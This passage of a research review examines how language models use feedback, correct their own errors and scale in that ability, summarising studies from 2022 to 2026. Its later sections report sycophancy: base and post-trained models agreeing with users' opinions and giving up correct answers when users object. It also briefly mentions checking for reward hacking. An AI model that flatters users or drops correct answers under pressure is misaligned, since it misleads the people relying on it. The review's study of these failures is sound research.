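With more pretraining, the models recovered from planted errors and mentioned their own mistakes more often, but pretraining was much more weakly linked to fixing those mistakes. Selection may partly explain this, because the set of self-made errors contains only problems that every checkpoint of a given model size had answered wrongly.

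Even the 0.76 is weak evidence about feedback, because "Wait," contains no information about the error, and Shah and colleagues counted every correct answer as reflection, including answers that never mentioned a mistake. A stronger checkpoint could score well by ignoring the flawed reasoning and solving the problem from scratch.

A further test on GSM8K-Platinum resembles feedback more closely. The researchers either replaced "Wait," with "Wait, I made a mistake", which works much like telling the model only that its answer is wrong, or removed the cue. Accuracy was highest with the longer cue and lowest with no cue. When "Wait," led a checkpoint to mention an error, the checkpoint did about as well as it did with the longer cue. So these base models could make some use of being told that an answer was wrong. Accuracy also rose with pretraining when there was no cue, so general problem-solving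 accounts for some of the growth.

Pretraining also reduced the influence of earlier text. After flawed reasoning, the checkpoints gave the wrong answer it led to a higher probability than the right one, but the gap narrowed as training went on and almost disappeared in some 32B checkpoints. This could also help models use feedback, since they often fail to revise because they continue a rejected attempt.

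Other studies also found that models well below the largest sizes have some ability to recover from errors. Shah and colleagues found that accuracy rose with size across Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* (2025) reports that every model tested, from 7 to 671 billion parameters, recovered from some planted errors. But base models seldom question their own reasoning unless prompted. In *From Emergence to Control* (2025), a pretrained model did so in only about 0.6% of cases on competition mathematics problems.

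### Overriding a familiar association

Following feedback often requires a model to abandon an answer to which it assigned a high probability. Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Larger language models do in-context learning differently*, tested a similar skill using demonstrations. Their prompts contained 16 examples of each class with the labels swapped, so enthusiastic film reviews were labeled "negative". They scored the answers against the true labels. A model that ignores the swap keeps its normal accuracy, one that guesses scores 50%, and one that follows the swap perfectly scores close to zero.

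Google's PaLM base models came in sizes of 8, 62 and 540 billion parameters. When the labels were swapped, the smaller models hardly changed their answers, but the large ones followed the swapped labels, and their accuracy fell as low as 31%. The accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002, which is not a base model, fell from 90.3% to 22.5%. In a related test, Wei and colleagues replaced the labels with meaningless words such as "foo" and "bar". On one task, which asks whether one sentence follows from another, the two smaller PaLM models were near chance and the largest was well above it.

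No base GPT-3 model scored below chance on the swapped labels, not even the one with 175 billion parameters. Yet that model could delete the words named in a correction more than a third of the time. A correction states what should change, whereas swapped labels require the model to infer the rule from 32 examples, against the ordinary meaning of the words. So a model can follow simple criticism before it can override strong associations from examples alone.

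Fine-tuning can also weaken or strengthen this ability. When the labels in the prompt were swapped, the instruction-tuned versions of PaLM never scored below chance against the true labels, even at 540 billion parameters, so tuning had removed the large base models' ability to follow swapped labels. *Symbol tuning improves in-context learning in language models* (2023) describes further fine-tuning on examples with arbitrary symbols as labels. Afterwards, models of every size tested followed swapped labels much better than their instruction-tuned versions, although the tuning data contained no swapped labels.

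*Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025), a later test of small models, found that they matched the swapped labels about half the time (51.6% on one set of film reviews and 52.6% on another). This is no better than guessing, which is enough to show that the models had not learned the new rule. The "semantic override rate" of exactly zero, which the paper also emphasizes, could not have been higher, because it counts only answers that match both the true label and the swapped one. No answer can do that when there are two labels and both are swapped.

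### Training on what feedback changes

Self-distillation indirectly measures how well a model uses feedback, because it works only if feedback in the prompt improves the model's predictions. Hübotter and colleagues compared it with GRPO on Qwen3 models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Self-distillation clearly outperformed GRPO in the larger models, but only slightly in the small ones. Among Qwen2.5-Instruct models, it did better than GRPO at 7 billion parameters but worse at 1.5 billion.

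Hübotter and colleagues also tried combining self-distillation with GRPO, giving GRPO's training signal nine-tenths of the weight. The combination did much better than self-distillation alone in the 0.6B Qwen3 model and slightly worse in the 8B one. This suggests that the smallest model's reaction to feedback was a poor guide to what it should change, and that the plain reward helped correct for this. They conclude that the ability to judge an attempt accurately in hindsight appears to emerge as models get larger.

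The evidence doesn't quite support that conclusion. The experiment measures how much a model benefits from training, not how much its next answer improves. All the models had already been through post-training, and none had more than 8 billion parameters. Larger models also had more useful prompts, because the prompts could include a model's own successful solutions, and larger models solve more problems.

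*On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026) found a similar pattern with feedback that a model generated for itself. In one method, a verifier commented on an answer, the generator revised it, and the results became preference data for further training. For a 1B model, this led to lower accuracy than a simpler method in which the verifier only judged answers. For a 12B model, it worked nearly as well as training with access to the correct answers. The 1B model may have done worse because it wrote bad comments, revised badly, or both.

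### Does the ability appear suddenly?

Researchers call an ability emergent if large models have it, small ones don't, and no one could have predicted it from the small models' results. The word-removal scores look like an example, because only the largest model scored above 10%. But Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argue in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many such jumps come from how researchers score answers.

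Suppose a model with N parameters gets each token right with probability p(N), and that p rises smoothly with N. If an answer has L tokens, and all of them must be correct, then

exact-match accuracy ≈ p(N)^L,

whereas the expected number of wrong tokens is about L(1 − p(N)). Raising p to a high power keeps the exact-match score close to zero until p is nearly 1, after which it climbs steeply. The number of wrong tokens falls steadily the whole time.

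The table applies this to answers of 30 tokens. The per-token accuracies are invented to illustrate the effect, and nobody measured them in GPT-3.

| | About 1B | About 6.7B | 175B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Invented accuracy per token | 0.87 | 0.92 | 0.97 |
| Expected number of wrong tokens | 3.9 | 2.4 | 0.9 |
| Exact match over 30 tokens | 1.5% | 8% | 40% |
| GPT-3's actual word-removal score | 1.7% | 8.2% | 38.5% |

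A modest, steady improvement per token would therefore produce a jump much like the one observed. The model sizes are also unevenly spaced. The 175B model is 26 times as large as the next largest, so much of the apparent suddenness could come from having no models in between.

The illustration assumes that every token is equally and independently likely to be wrong, which Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge is not true of real text. The assumption is especially doubtful for this task because most of the answer repeats the sentence in the prompt, and the model makes only a few real decisions, such as whether to skip "jerk". If there were three such decisions and the rest of the copying were perfect, the same scores would imply an accuracy per decision of about 26%, 43% and 73%. That is a rise of about 21 points for every tenfold increase in size, a large but gradual improvement, although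 the smallest model, at 23%, fits this trend less well. The scoring argument therefore casts doubt on the sudden jump, but it does not show that small models were nearly as good as large ones at following the correction.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on GPT-3 models doing arithmetic. Accuracy on four-digit addition jumped with model size, but scores rose smoothly when the same outputs were given partial credit. Testing on more problems showed that even the smallest models performed above chance. In BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, more than 92% of the abilities that other researchers had labelled emergent appeared under one of two all-or-nothing measures.

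Some jumps in performance remain when the measure changes. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) reports three text-generation tasks on which performance still jumped under every partial-credit measure available. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) found jumps under continuous measures once the pretraining loss fell below a threshold. It also criticizes some of the smooth measures. Two models that ignore the question entirely can get very different scores on one of them, so a smooth improvement may not reflect any growth in the ability being tested. A 2025 survey, *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models*, lists modular arithmetic and some translation tasks among those that still show a jump when the measure changes.

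Partial credit can also reward the wrong thing. On a word-unscrambling task, *U-shaped and Inverted-U Scaling behind Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2024) found that the number of token errors fell steadily and then levelled off, but was a poor guide to how many words a model got right. The problem is worse for revision. A model that ignores "Don't include n" and resubmits `list(range(1, n + 1))` would get almost full marks because nearly every token is right. A better continuous measure would be the drop in the probability of `+ 1` after the comment. Measuring this at every model size could show whether the response to criticism grows smoothly.

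### Measurements from 2026

Recent models allow comparisons across a wide range of sizes within a single family. In *Exact Feedback Is Not Control*, a program checks each draft against a set of constraints and reports every remaining violation, such as how many words the model must add or remove. The model can revise up to eight times. The paper uses 480 tasks of each of three kinds: hitting an exact word count while keeping certain words, placing required words in the right positions, and combining a set number of sentences with other limits. The figures below are averages across the three kinds, and the gain is the final score minus the first draft's score.

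| Model | First draft | After revisions | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 1.7B | 16.3% | 17.4% | +1.1 |
| Qwen3 4B | 25.4% | 32.4% | +7.1 |
| Qwen3 8B | 29.3% | 38.1% | +8.9 |
| Qwen3 14B | 23.7% | 43.2% | +19.4 |
| Qwen3 32B | 33.5% | 56.0% | +22.6 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 36.0% | 75.8% | +39.8 |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 25.1% | 72.6% | +47.5 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 57.9% | 99.8% | +41.9 |

All these models are post-trained. Within Qwen3, the gain from feedback rises with each increase in model size, and the smallest model improves very little after eight rounds of perfect feedback. Better first drafts probably don't fully explain the rise, because the 14B model started below the 8B model and finished above it.

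Some of the smaller gains may not come from the feedback at all. Qwen3 8B met the word-count constraints in 1.9% of first drafts and 9.6% of tasks after revision. Nine independent attempts at a success rate of 1.9% would solve up to 16% of tasks, so retrying without feedback might have worked better. For Llama 3.1 8B, the same calculation gives at most 27%, far below the 79.4% the model reached.

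The 70B Llama model gained more from feedback than the 8B model on all three kinds of task, though it finished slightly behind because its first drafts were much worse. It also fixed a larger share of its failures on the word-count and word-position tasks, but the 8B model fixed a larger share on the sentence tasks.

Model size predicts the ability to use feedback much better within a family than between families. A smaller model can be far better at using feedback than a larger one with different training. When Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 14B started from the same first drafts, written by Qwen3 14B, Llama satisfied the word-count constraints in 84.6% of tasks and Qwen3 in only 15.8%. Across six such comparisons with three other models, all at least as large, Llama's lead ranged from 42.5 to 77.1 points. One possible reason for Qwen3's low score is that it ran without its reasoning mode, which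 might have helped it count.

Klissarov and colleagues tested models on harder problems, with a teacher that commented in ordinary language. They found that larger Gemini 2.5 models tended to do better over several turns, and that GPT-5 generally gained more than Gemini 2.5 Pro. The sizes of these models are not public, and all of them left many problems unsolved. Similarly, the largest Qwen2.5 model learned customer-service labels from rewards in the prompt much better than the smallest did.

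Li (2026), in *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction*, reports the opposite pattern when models check their own work without outside feedback, with the most accurate of three models correcting the smallest share of its errors. On 500 arithmetic word problems, DeepSeek-Chat got 94% right on the first try and then corrected 16.7% of its errors. GPT-3.5 got 66% right and corrected 26.8% of its errors, and Claude 3 Haiku got 70% right and corrected 29.1%. Li calls this a paradox and suggests that stronger models make deeper errors.

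There may be no paradox. DeepSeek made only 30 errors and corrected five, so the 95% confidence interval for its correction rate is wide, from 6% to 35%. Even if the difference is real, the models were correcting different errors. A strong model has already solved the easier problems, so the ones it gets wrong are likely to be hard for any model. A fair test would give every model the same failed attempts, as the comparison of Llama with Qwen3 did.

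### Which parts of the skill improve

To revise successfully, a model has to understand the comment, find the fault, know how to fix it, and make the change without damaging the rest. If these four steps were independent, their probabilities would multiply. A model that managed each step 50% of the time would succeed in 6% of cases, and one that managed each step 80% of the time would succeed in 41%. Gradual progress on every step could therefore produce a jump in overall success.

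*Multi-Step Reasoning in Korean and the Emergent Mirage* (2025) found a similar pattern in reasoning, where models scored almost nothing until training compute reached a certain level and then improved abruptly. The paper attributes this to errors that accumulate from step to step, since the last step of some problems was only simple division. Compute also mattered more than size, and a 14B model did better than a 32B model trained on a third as many tokens.

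Larger models are better at finding errors in their own reasoning, at least when the reasoning has a clear structure. In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) had eight instruction-tuned models with 3 to 120 billion parameters write their reasoning one step at a time. When an answer was wrong, they told the model so and asked it for the first faulty step. Larger models located that step more precisely. Restarting from just before it corrected 34% more wrong solutions than the same procedure did with reasoning written as continuous text.

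A model may be able to find an error without being inclined to look for one. Tsui found that large models were about as likely as small ones to miss errors in their own replies while correcting the same errors in a user's message. In Li's results, willingness to report an error also had little to do with fixing it. GPT-3.5 recognized 82% of its wrong answers and Claude 3 Haiku only 10%, but they corrected almost the same share.

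Knowing how to fix a mistake probably depends most directly on general capability, because a model that cannot solve a problem is unlikely to repair a failed solution to it. This would explain why Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained so much from a bare verdict on its programs while weaker coding models gained almost nothing. A comment that contains the fix makes this part easier, so large models should have less of an advantage when feedback is more explicit. The experiments covered here vary too many things at once to test that prediction.

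The ability to edit a text without damaging the rest of it improves less regularly with model size. The three smallest GPT-3 models did worse at word removal than a program that ignored the correction and deleted every insult, so they must often have failed to reproduce the rest of the sentence. In 2026 models, the problem is more often the size of the edit. *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* gives models fixed drafts and asks them to add or remove between 1 and 50 words. Qwen3 32B could remove too many words when asked to shorten a draft, and it added too few when asked to lengthen one. Larger Qwen3 models did not consistently come closer to the requested change than smaller ones, though they succeeded more often over several rounds.

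The base version of Llama 3.1 8B carried information about the requested change in length but often failed to make the change. The researchers trained a simple classifier on the vector at the last token of the prompt, just before the model began to revise. From the base model's vector, the classifier could tell whether the draft was too long or too short 90.1% of the time. The base model changed the length in the requested direction only 30.7% of the time, and it left the word count unchanged in almost half of cases. The comment had stated the direction in words, so the classifier's accuracy shows only that the information reached the end of the network, not that the model used it.

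The instruction-tuned version, with the same number of parameters, edited in the right direction 90.1% of the time. Its vectors were no better at indicating the direction (88.0%), but they were much better at distinguishing a request to change 2 words from one to change 10. In Qwen3 8B, tuning raised correct edits only from 39.1% to 47.4%, and the model more often left the length unchanged.

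## When feedback is ignored, or followed although it is wrong

A model can keep a wrong answer after a correct comment, as the base Llama model often did when it left the length of a draft unchanged. It can also give up a right answer because someone objected to it. A test with only accurate comments misses the second failure and may even reward it, since a model that changes its answer after every objection never keeps a wrong answer in such a test.

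### Correct feedback that changes nothing

Jiang and colleagues measured how much good feedback models fail to use. Five post-trained models, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended thinking, worked on nine sets of problems for up to ten rounds. GPT-4.1 mini wrote the feedback, using the correct answer, all earlier attempts and, where one existed, a worked solution. Once a model solved a problem, it counted as solved in all later rounds, so scores could not fall.

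Every model levelled off below its target, the accuracy it would have reached by fully using the feedback. Most of the improvement came in the first two to four rounds. On the AIME, even the best models finished 15% to 25% below the target. On an invented task that applies the rules of base-16 multiplication to ordinary numbers, no model got more than 20% right.

The multiple-choice results are the clearest evidence that lack of knowledge can't explain why models repeat rejected answers. MMLU, a general knowledge test, has four options per question, so a model that never repeated a rejected option would be right by its fourth attempt even if it knew nothing. But the models often kept returning to the same one or two options after being told those were wrong.

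OpenAI's o4-mini then classified the problems that Claude 3.7 never solved. Depending on the dataset, it labelled 63% to 100% of them "feedback resistance", meaning that the comments were clear and correct but the model still failed. Human annotators agreed with its labels 96% of the time. But the label covers several kinds of failure, such as ignoring the comment, or understanding it but being unable to do the mathematics. The 100% figure for AIME is also based on very few problems, since the 2024 competition had only 30.

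None of the causes that Jiang and colleagues tested explained the resistance. The models were no more likely to resist feedback on answers to which they had given high probability, on subjects with heavily viewed Wikipedia pages, or on problems that take many steps. Different models also kept failing on different questions, so the difficulty of the questions alone does not explain the resistance.

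Raising the sampling temperature each round hardly helped. Drawing 25 answers and discarding any that the model had already tried worked better, but scores still fell short of the target. The old attempts in the prompt may explain this by encouraging repetition, as they did in several experiments described earlier. Running the test without those attempts would show how much of the problem they cause.

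Klissarov and colleagues found similar limits in Gemini 2.5 models and GPT-5 on four benchmarks, which cover applied mathematics, abstract visual puzzles, competitive programming and a mixed set of hard reasoning tasks. The teacher can be the same model as the student, with the solution or the test results in its prompt. It almost never revealed the answer but could describe errors in detail, yet many problems remained unsolved after several turns.

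Their main example of stubbornness is less clear than it looks. Gemini 2.5 Flash had to find the leading-order behaviour of the solution to a differential equation, meaning the part that matters most when z = x − t is very large. It answered −1/z, and gave exactly the same answer after each of two comments, the second time without any reasoning. If the solution depends only on z, the equation becomes

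−U′ + U²U′ = U″ − 1/z².

The repeated answer, U = −1/z, satisfies the equation as printed, because substituting it makes both sides equal −1/z² to leading order. Following the second comment would have meant cancelling a smaller term, which would not change the leading-order answer. The paper shortens the question, and the missing part may rule out solutions that fade to zero. If it doesn't, there was some reason to keep the answer.

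Newer models do better, at least on easier corrections. In *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect*, Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2026) had Gemini 3 Flash plant errors in OpenAI o3's answers to 500 difficult requests. Typical errors swapped cause and effect or deleted a crucial condition from a database command. Two models then revised the faulty answers, with and without simulated user feedback. They also revised answers from real conversations in which the user had complained. The table shows how often a judge model found the problem fixed.

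| Model revising | Planted errors, no feedback | Planted errors, with feedback | Real complaints, no feedback | Real complaints, with feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 86.3% | 95.6% | 70% | 89% |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.7% | 77.9% | 26% | 53% |

The gains are large, especially for the smaller model. The figures for planted errors are fairly reliable, because the judge mostly agreed with human annotators (a Cohen's kappa of 0.81, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would produce). The kappa was only 0.24 for real complaints, so those figures are rough.

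These results are compatible with Jiang and colleagues' findings. An answer with one planted error is otherwise sound, and fixing it is much easier than solving a competition problem that the model has already failed. GPT-5.6 Sol also had an easier task when it met nearly all the constraints on its writing after exact feedback. On hard problems, it is often unclear whether the model didn't use the comment or couldn't do what the comment required.

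Don-Yehiya and colleagues also found that some studies may underestimate the use of feedback, because a model that judges revisions as wholes may overlook an error and therefore its correction. Their judge often preferred the revision written without feedback. When only the revision with feedback had fixed the planted error, the judge chose Gemini's corrected version just 54.6% of the time. For real complaints, the figure was 34%.

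### Training a model to respond

Klissarov and colleagues then trained models to use comments. A student model attempts a problem, and a program checks the answer. If the answer is wrong, the teacher comments and the student tries again. In reinforcement learning, the student gets a reward of 1 if it solves the problem within a set number of turns and 0 otherwise.

The clearest evidence comes from Gemma 3 12B, which was trained on competition mathematics. Supervised fine-tuning on solutions and ordinary reinforcement learning on single answers both improved its first attempts about as much as training on conversations did. But only the model trained on conversations had a lead that grew with each turn, so better first attempts can't explain its advantage.

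The researchers also trained Gemini 2.5 Flash on mathematics conversations and tested it on other subjects, with a teacher giving feedback. The table shows success rates in percent.

| Task | No extra training | Trained on single answers | Trained on conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI) | 20.5 | 20.5 | 23.6 |
| Programming (Codeforces) | 33.3 | 32.8 | 37.0 |
| Linguistic puzzles (Linguini) | 42.0 | 42.4 | 56.0 |
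| Average | 31.9 | 31.9 | 38.9 |

About two thirds of the average gain comes from the linguistic puzzles, and the gains on the other two tasks are modest. Still, conversation training helped on all three tasks, while single-answer training never helped by more than half a point. The model also did better on seven of ten multi-turn tasks that had no teacher, such as navigating a maze, and gained about 5 points on average.

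Learning from comments can be both an emergent property and a trainable skill, although Klissarov and colleagues describe it only as trainable. Their method would have nothing to reward if the student never used a comment. The transfer from mathematics to linguistics also makes more sense if training strengthened a general ability that was already there. CodeGen-Mono's quick improvement at repairing programs also suggests an existing ability.

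The results do count against the stronger view that the ability to use feedback arrives fully formed once a model is large enough. On HardMath2, the applied mathematics benchmark, conversation training brought Flash almost level with the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro, so Flash could have used comments much better than it did. Ordinary training may have left this ability undeveloped, or earlier post-training may have weakened it and the conversations restored it, as MINT's results for tuned models might suggest. Repeating the experiment from a base checkpoint would help to distinguish these explanations.

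### When the critic is the model itself

Without a teacher, the model has to find the error as well as correct it. In *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023) asked preference-trained chat models to answer a question, review the answer and then answer again. Earlier studies had reported that this worked, but they used the correct answers to decide when the model should stop revising. The table shows accuracy with and without that help.

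| Model and questions | First answer | After one review | After two reviews | Stopping once the answer is right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, arithmetic | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-3.5, common sense | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% | 89.7% |
| GPT-4, arithmetic | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4, common sense | 82.0% | 79.5% | 80.0% | 85.5% |

Without the stopping rule, every model ended up less accurate than it started. Accuracy fell most when GPT-3.5 reviewed its answers to common-sense questions. Several options looked plausible, and asking the model to look for problems was enough to make it choose a different one. On arithmetic, Llama 2 70B chat's accuracy fell from 62.0% to 36.5%.

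The last column is less impressive than it looks because the common-sense questions have only five options. After learning that its first answer was wrong, a model that guessed at random among the other four would find the right one within two more tries half the time. Such guessing alone would raise GPT-3.5 from 75.8% to 87.9%, only 1.8 points below its actual score.

Huang and colleagues concluded that the models couldn't judge whether their own reasoning was correct, and found that other apparent benefits of self-criticism disappeared in fairer comparisons. When copies of a model debated an arithmetic problem and produced nine responses in total, they were right 83.0% of the time, compared with 88.2% for a majority vote over nine independent responses. When a model had to write sentences containing a list of words, a clearer initial request scored 81.8%, and asking the model to correct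 the result lowered the score to 75.1%.

The experiments of Tyen and colleagues suggest that the main difficulty is finding the error, because models corrected many wrong answers once they were told where the error was. Asking a model to check every step more thoroughly didn't solve this problem and made it more likely to report mistakes in correct reasoning. A small classifier trained on other tasks located errors better than a large prompted model, so the reasoning contained enough information to find them.

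Models have improved since then. Even models without fine-tuning for long reasoning can recover from errors planted in their own work, and *Language Models can perform Single-Utterance Self-Correction of Perturbed Reasoning* concludes that reasoning models amplify a trait already present. Without any feedback, Gemini 3 Flash fixed 86.3% of the errors planted in another model's answers. But every answer in that test contained an error, so the test couldn't measure how often Gemini would have made a correct answer wrong, which was the main problem in 2023.

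Training can also teach a model to write better criticism. In another experiment, Klissarov and colleagues trained the student to predict the teacher's comments from the conversation, without the solution that the teacher had. At test time, the student both answered and commented on its own answers. It improved more over several turns than models without this training, and even did better than it had with a teacher that had the solution. This last result is surprising, and the paper does little to explain it. Comments in its own style may be easier for the model to use.

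### Why a test needs false feedback

Asking a model to review its answer works like a mild objection, which is unjustified when the answer was right. Most tests with an outside critic avoid this problem because the critic comments only when the model is wrong. In these tests, feedback cannot turn a correct answer into a wrong one, and it is easy to mistake a model that merely complies with feedback for one that understands it.

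Suppose a model answers a share a of the questions correctly. When told that it is wrong, it corrects a share c of its wrong answers and keeps a share k of its right ones. If the critic speaks only when the answer is wrong, the final accuracy is

a + (1 − a)c,

which can't be lower than a. If the critic objects to every answer, it is

ak + (1 − a)c.

Only the second formula contains k. The table gives an invented example with four-option questions and a first-try accuracy of 60%. When either model changes an answer, it picks one of the other three options at random.

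| Model | Critic objects only to wrong answers | Critic objects to every answer |
|---|---|---|
| Changes every criticized answer | 73% | 13% |
| Changes every wrong answer but keeps 90% of right ones | 73% | 67% |

With an accurate critic, the two models look identical, and both seem to gain 13 points from feedback. Testing them with false objections shows that one of them cannot tell whether its answers are right.

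Real models can also improve for reasons that have nothing to do with what the feedback says. *Chain-of-Experience for Continual LLM Improvement* (2026) gave GPT-5 mini and o4-mini the same verdict on every answer to mathematics problems, regardless of whether it was true. Scores fell at first and then recovered. Both models gained more when every verdict was "incorrect" than when every verdict was "correct", apparently because bad news made them check their work. A study that compared feedback with no feedback would have counted this as learning from the verdicts, although a constant verdict contains no information. (The method also used a form of majority voting, which probably helped.)

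Shuffled comments, like those in the CodeGen-Mono experiment, are a useful but incomplete control. A model could pass that test and still follow any comment that sounded relevant, including one describing a nonexistent bug in a correct program. To rule this out, researchers would have to give the model plausible but mistaken criticism of correct work.

### Do base models agree with the user?

Perez and colleagues at Anthropic reported in 2022 that base models can be sycophantic. In one of their prompts, Alice, a researcher in natural language processing, introduces herself, says that she disagrees with a claim about her field, and asks whether the Assistant agrees with it. Larger models sided with the user much more often than smaller ones, even without RLHF, and the amount of RLHF made little difference. Many researchers blame sycophancy on preference training, because people tend to rate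 agreeable answers highly, but these results suggest that it isn't the only cause.

The blogger nostalgebraist (2023), in *openai api base models are not sycophantic at any size*, found this strange because a base model has no particular basis for predicting confidently that an unknown "Assistant" shares Alice's opinion. On the questions about NLP research, OpenAI's largest base GPT-3 model gave the user's view an average probability of 53.7%, where 50% would be neutral, and model size made no difference. An OpenAI employee reported 56.7% for base GPT-4. The fine-tuned models text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 were strongly sycophantic.

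The two studies differed in several ways, and nostalgebraist checked the obvious ones:

- Perez and colleagues counted how often the user's view was the more probable answer, whereas nostalgebraist averaged its probability. Switching to their measure gave very similar results.
- Their prompt ended with "I believe the best answer is", which nostalgebraist had left out. Adding it raised GPT-3's figure to 56.7% and lowered that of a newer base model, davinci-002, from 53.5% to 52.6%.
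- Anthropic sometimes trained models to imitate their own behaviour under a prompt full of polite conversations, which could have made a supposed base model agreeable. Perez said that the study had not used this method.

The remaining explanation is a difference between the models themselves, most likely in their training text. Perez and colleagues suggested that the web contains many conversations between like-minded people. OpenAI's models also learned from web text, though, so this explains why a base model might be sycophantic but not why only Anthropic's were.

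Results for other base models are mixed. *Simple synthetic data reduces sycophancy in large language models* (2023) found that sycophancy grew with the size of Google's PaLM models and that instruction tuning increased it further. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, late 2026) tested three open model families after each stage of training. (This Yang team is not the one that studied copying and composition.) The table shows two of the paper's measures, in percent: how often the model took the user's side on questions from Perez and colleagues' test, and how often it gave up a correct answer to a mathematical or medical question after the user argued against it.

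| Measure | Model | Base | Supervised | Preference-trained | Final |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agrees with the user's opinion | SmolLM3 3B | 71.4 | 91.8 | 91.8 | 91.7 |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 71.6 | 79.6 | 81.8 | 93.5 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 72.1 | 84.8 | 92.0 | 93.5 |
| Gives up a correct answer | SmolLM3 3B | 65.9 | 53.4 | 48.0 | 42.6 |
| | OLMo 3 7B | 78.4 | 60.5 | 63.8 | 67.9 |
| | Tülu 3 8B | 59.0 | 50.9 | 45.1 | 45.7 |

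These base models agreed with the user well over half the time, though less often than the finished models. They were also more likely than almost all the later checkpoints to abandon a correct answer. Across three benchmarks, preference training raised the score in only four of nine cases, by 4.2 points on average. Reinforcement learning on checkable rewards produced the biggest late increase in agreement with opinions, 11.7 points for OLMo 3.

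Preference training has still not been entirely ruled out as a cause. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that its influence could have reached the supervised models through training data written by chatbots, and it may have reached the base models too. Their 72% is also hard to compare with nostalgebraist's 54%, because it covers politics and philosophy as well as NLP research and is based on a judge model's assessment of written answers.

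Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, argue that the word covers two different behaviours. They tested 13 checkpoints on multiple-choice questions and measured how firmly a model held its answer as well as whether it changed. If p₀ is the model's probability before anyone makes a claim, â is its own answer and x is the wrong answer that someone suggests, then

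firmness = log p₀(â) − log p₀(x).

The push is the amount by which the suggestion reduces the original answer's lead over the suggested answer x, and the model can switch to x only if the push is at least as large as the lead. Post-training made this lead much larger, so a finished model may change its answer less often than its base version even though the suggestion influences it just as much.

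When the claim came before the question, every base model shifted toward the claimed answer, and a professor's claim had more effect than one from a stranger who was usually wrong. The sources had almost the same order of influence on finished models. But mentioning an option without endorsing it had at least half the effect of the professor's statement, so part of this apparent deference is a tendency to repeat a letter that has just appeared in the prompt.

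When the user objected to an answer with "Are you sure? I don't think that's right", the three base models that could be tested kept most of their correct answers. Every post-trained checkpoint gave up more correct answers than its base model did when the objections were equally firm. This tendency was already present after supervised fine-tuning. DPO reduced it in Tülu 3, but it grew at each stage in OLMo 2.

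Naming an alternative had a stronger effect. When the user replied, for example, "I think the answer is B", the post-trained models switched to the wrong option on 61% to 100% of the questions they had answered correctly. The OLMo 2 models gave up all the answers they had held most firmly. An objection is some evidence that an answer is wrong, but a model that weighed the evidence would give up its firmest answers less often. Qwen2.5 Instruct gave up only about a quarter of them.

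This distinction explains much of the disagreement, because Perez and colleagues tested opinions stated before the question. It doesn't explain why Yang and colleagues' base models abandoned so many correct answers. Llama 3.1 8B, the base model for Tülu 3, gave up 59.0% of its correct answers in their test, where users gave reasons and cited sources in increasingly forceful rebuttals. In Yao and colleagues' test, it gave up few when the user objected without offering a reason or an alternative, but switched about half the time when the user named an alternative. The model seems to resist doubt but not a specific counterclaim, which is a serious weakness if it is meant to learn from criticism, since useful criticism is usually specific.

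Researchers call sycophancy progressive when a model gives in to the user and ends up with the right answer, and regressive when it ends up with a wrong one. Progressive sycophancy can look just like learning, though the model may be doing the same thing in both cases. Klissarov and colleagues raise this concern about their own training, which rewards student models for acting on comments from a teacher that has the solution. A student that always accepted the teacher's comments would do well in training but badly with a mistaken user.

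### Feedback in the prompt or in the weights

A prompt can hold a limited amount of feedback, and a model may ignore some of it, so training on the feedback might work better. Ye and Benton (2026), in *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, compared the two approaches on tasks where no program can check the answer. Qwen3-8B wrote short stories, and Claude Haiku 4.5 planned experiments in AI alignment research. Stronger Claude models stood in for the human expert, writing detailed comments and giving scores out of 100.

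The feedback mostly went to a grader and not to the model doing the writing. The grader was a copy of the same weaker model, and its scores served as rewards for training the writer. Ye and Benton taught the grader either by putting guidance based on the expert's comments in its prompt or by fine-tuning it on them. They then measured how much of the possible improvement the writer achieved:

performance gap recovered = (S − S₀) / (S* − S₀),

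where S is the expert's score for the trained writer, S₀ its score before training, and S* its score after training directly on the expert's grades. Direct training raised scores by 39 points for stories and 18 for research plans, but needed on the order of 100,000 grades.

| How the feedback was used | Stories | Research plans |
|---|---|---|
| To rewrite the writer's prompt, with its weights fixed | 0% | 25% |
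| Not at all (grader with a plain prompt) | 8% | 39% |
| In the grader's prompt | up to 35% | up to 35% |
| To fine-tune the grader | about 80% to 100% | 100% |

Putting feedback in the grader's prompt recovered about a third of the gap, while fine-tuning closed or nearly closed it. For research plans, a grader with feedback in its prompt did slightly worse than one with no feedback. Ye and Benton suggest that more capable models may benefit less from explicit guidance on how to grade.

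The comparison somewhat favours fine-tuning, which had more expert data. For stories, the prompting method used about a fiftieth as many expert samples as direct training. The fine-tuning runs that recovered 80% used as little as a twentieth, which is still 2.5 times as many as the prompting method. Most of the prompting method's samples went toward choosing between prompts and checking for reward hacking. Each set of written guidance drew on only ten graded stories, while fine-tuning used thousands.

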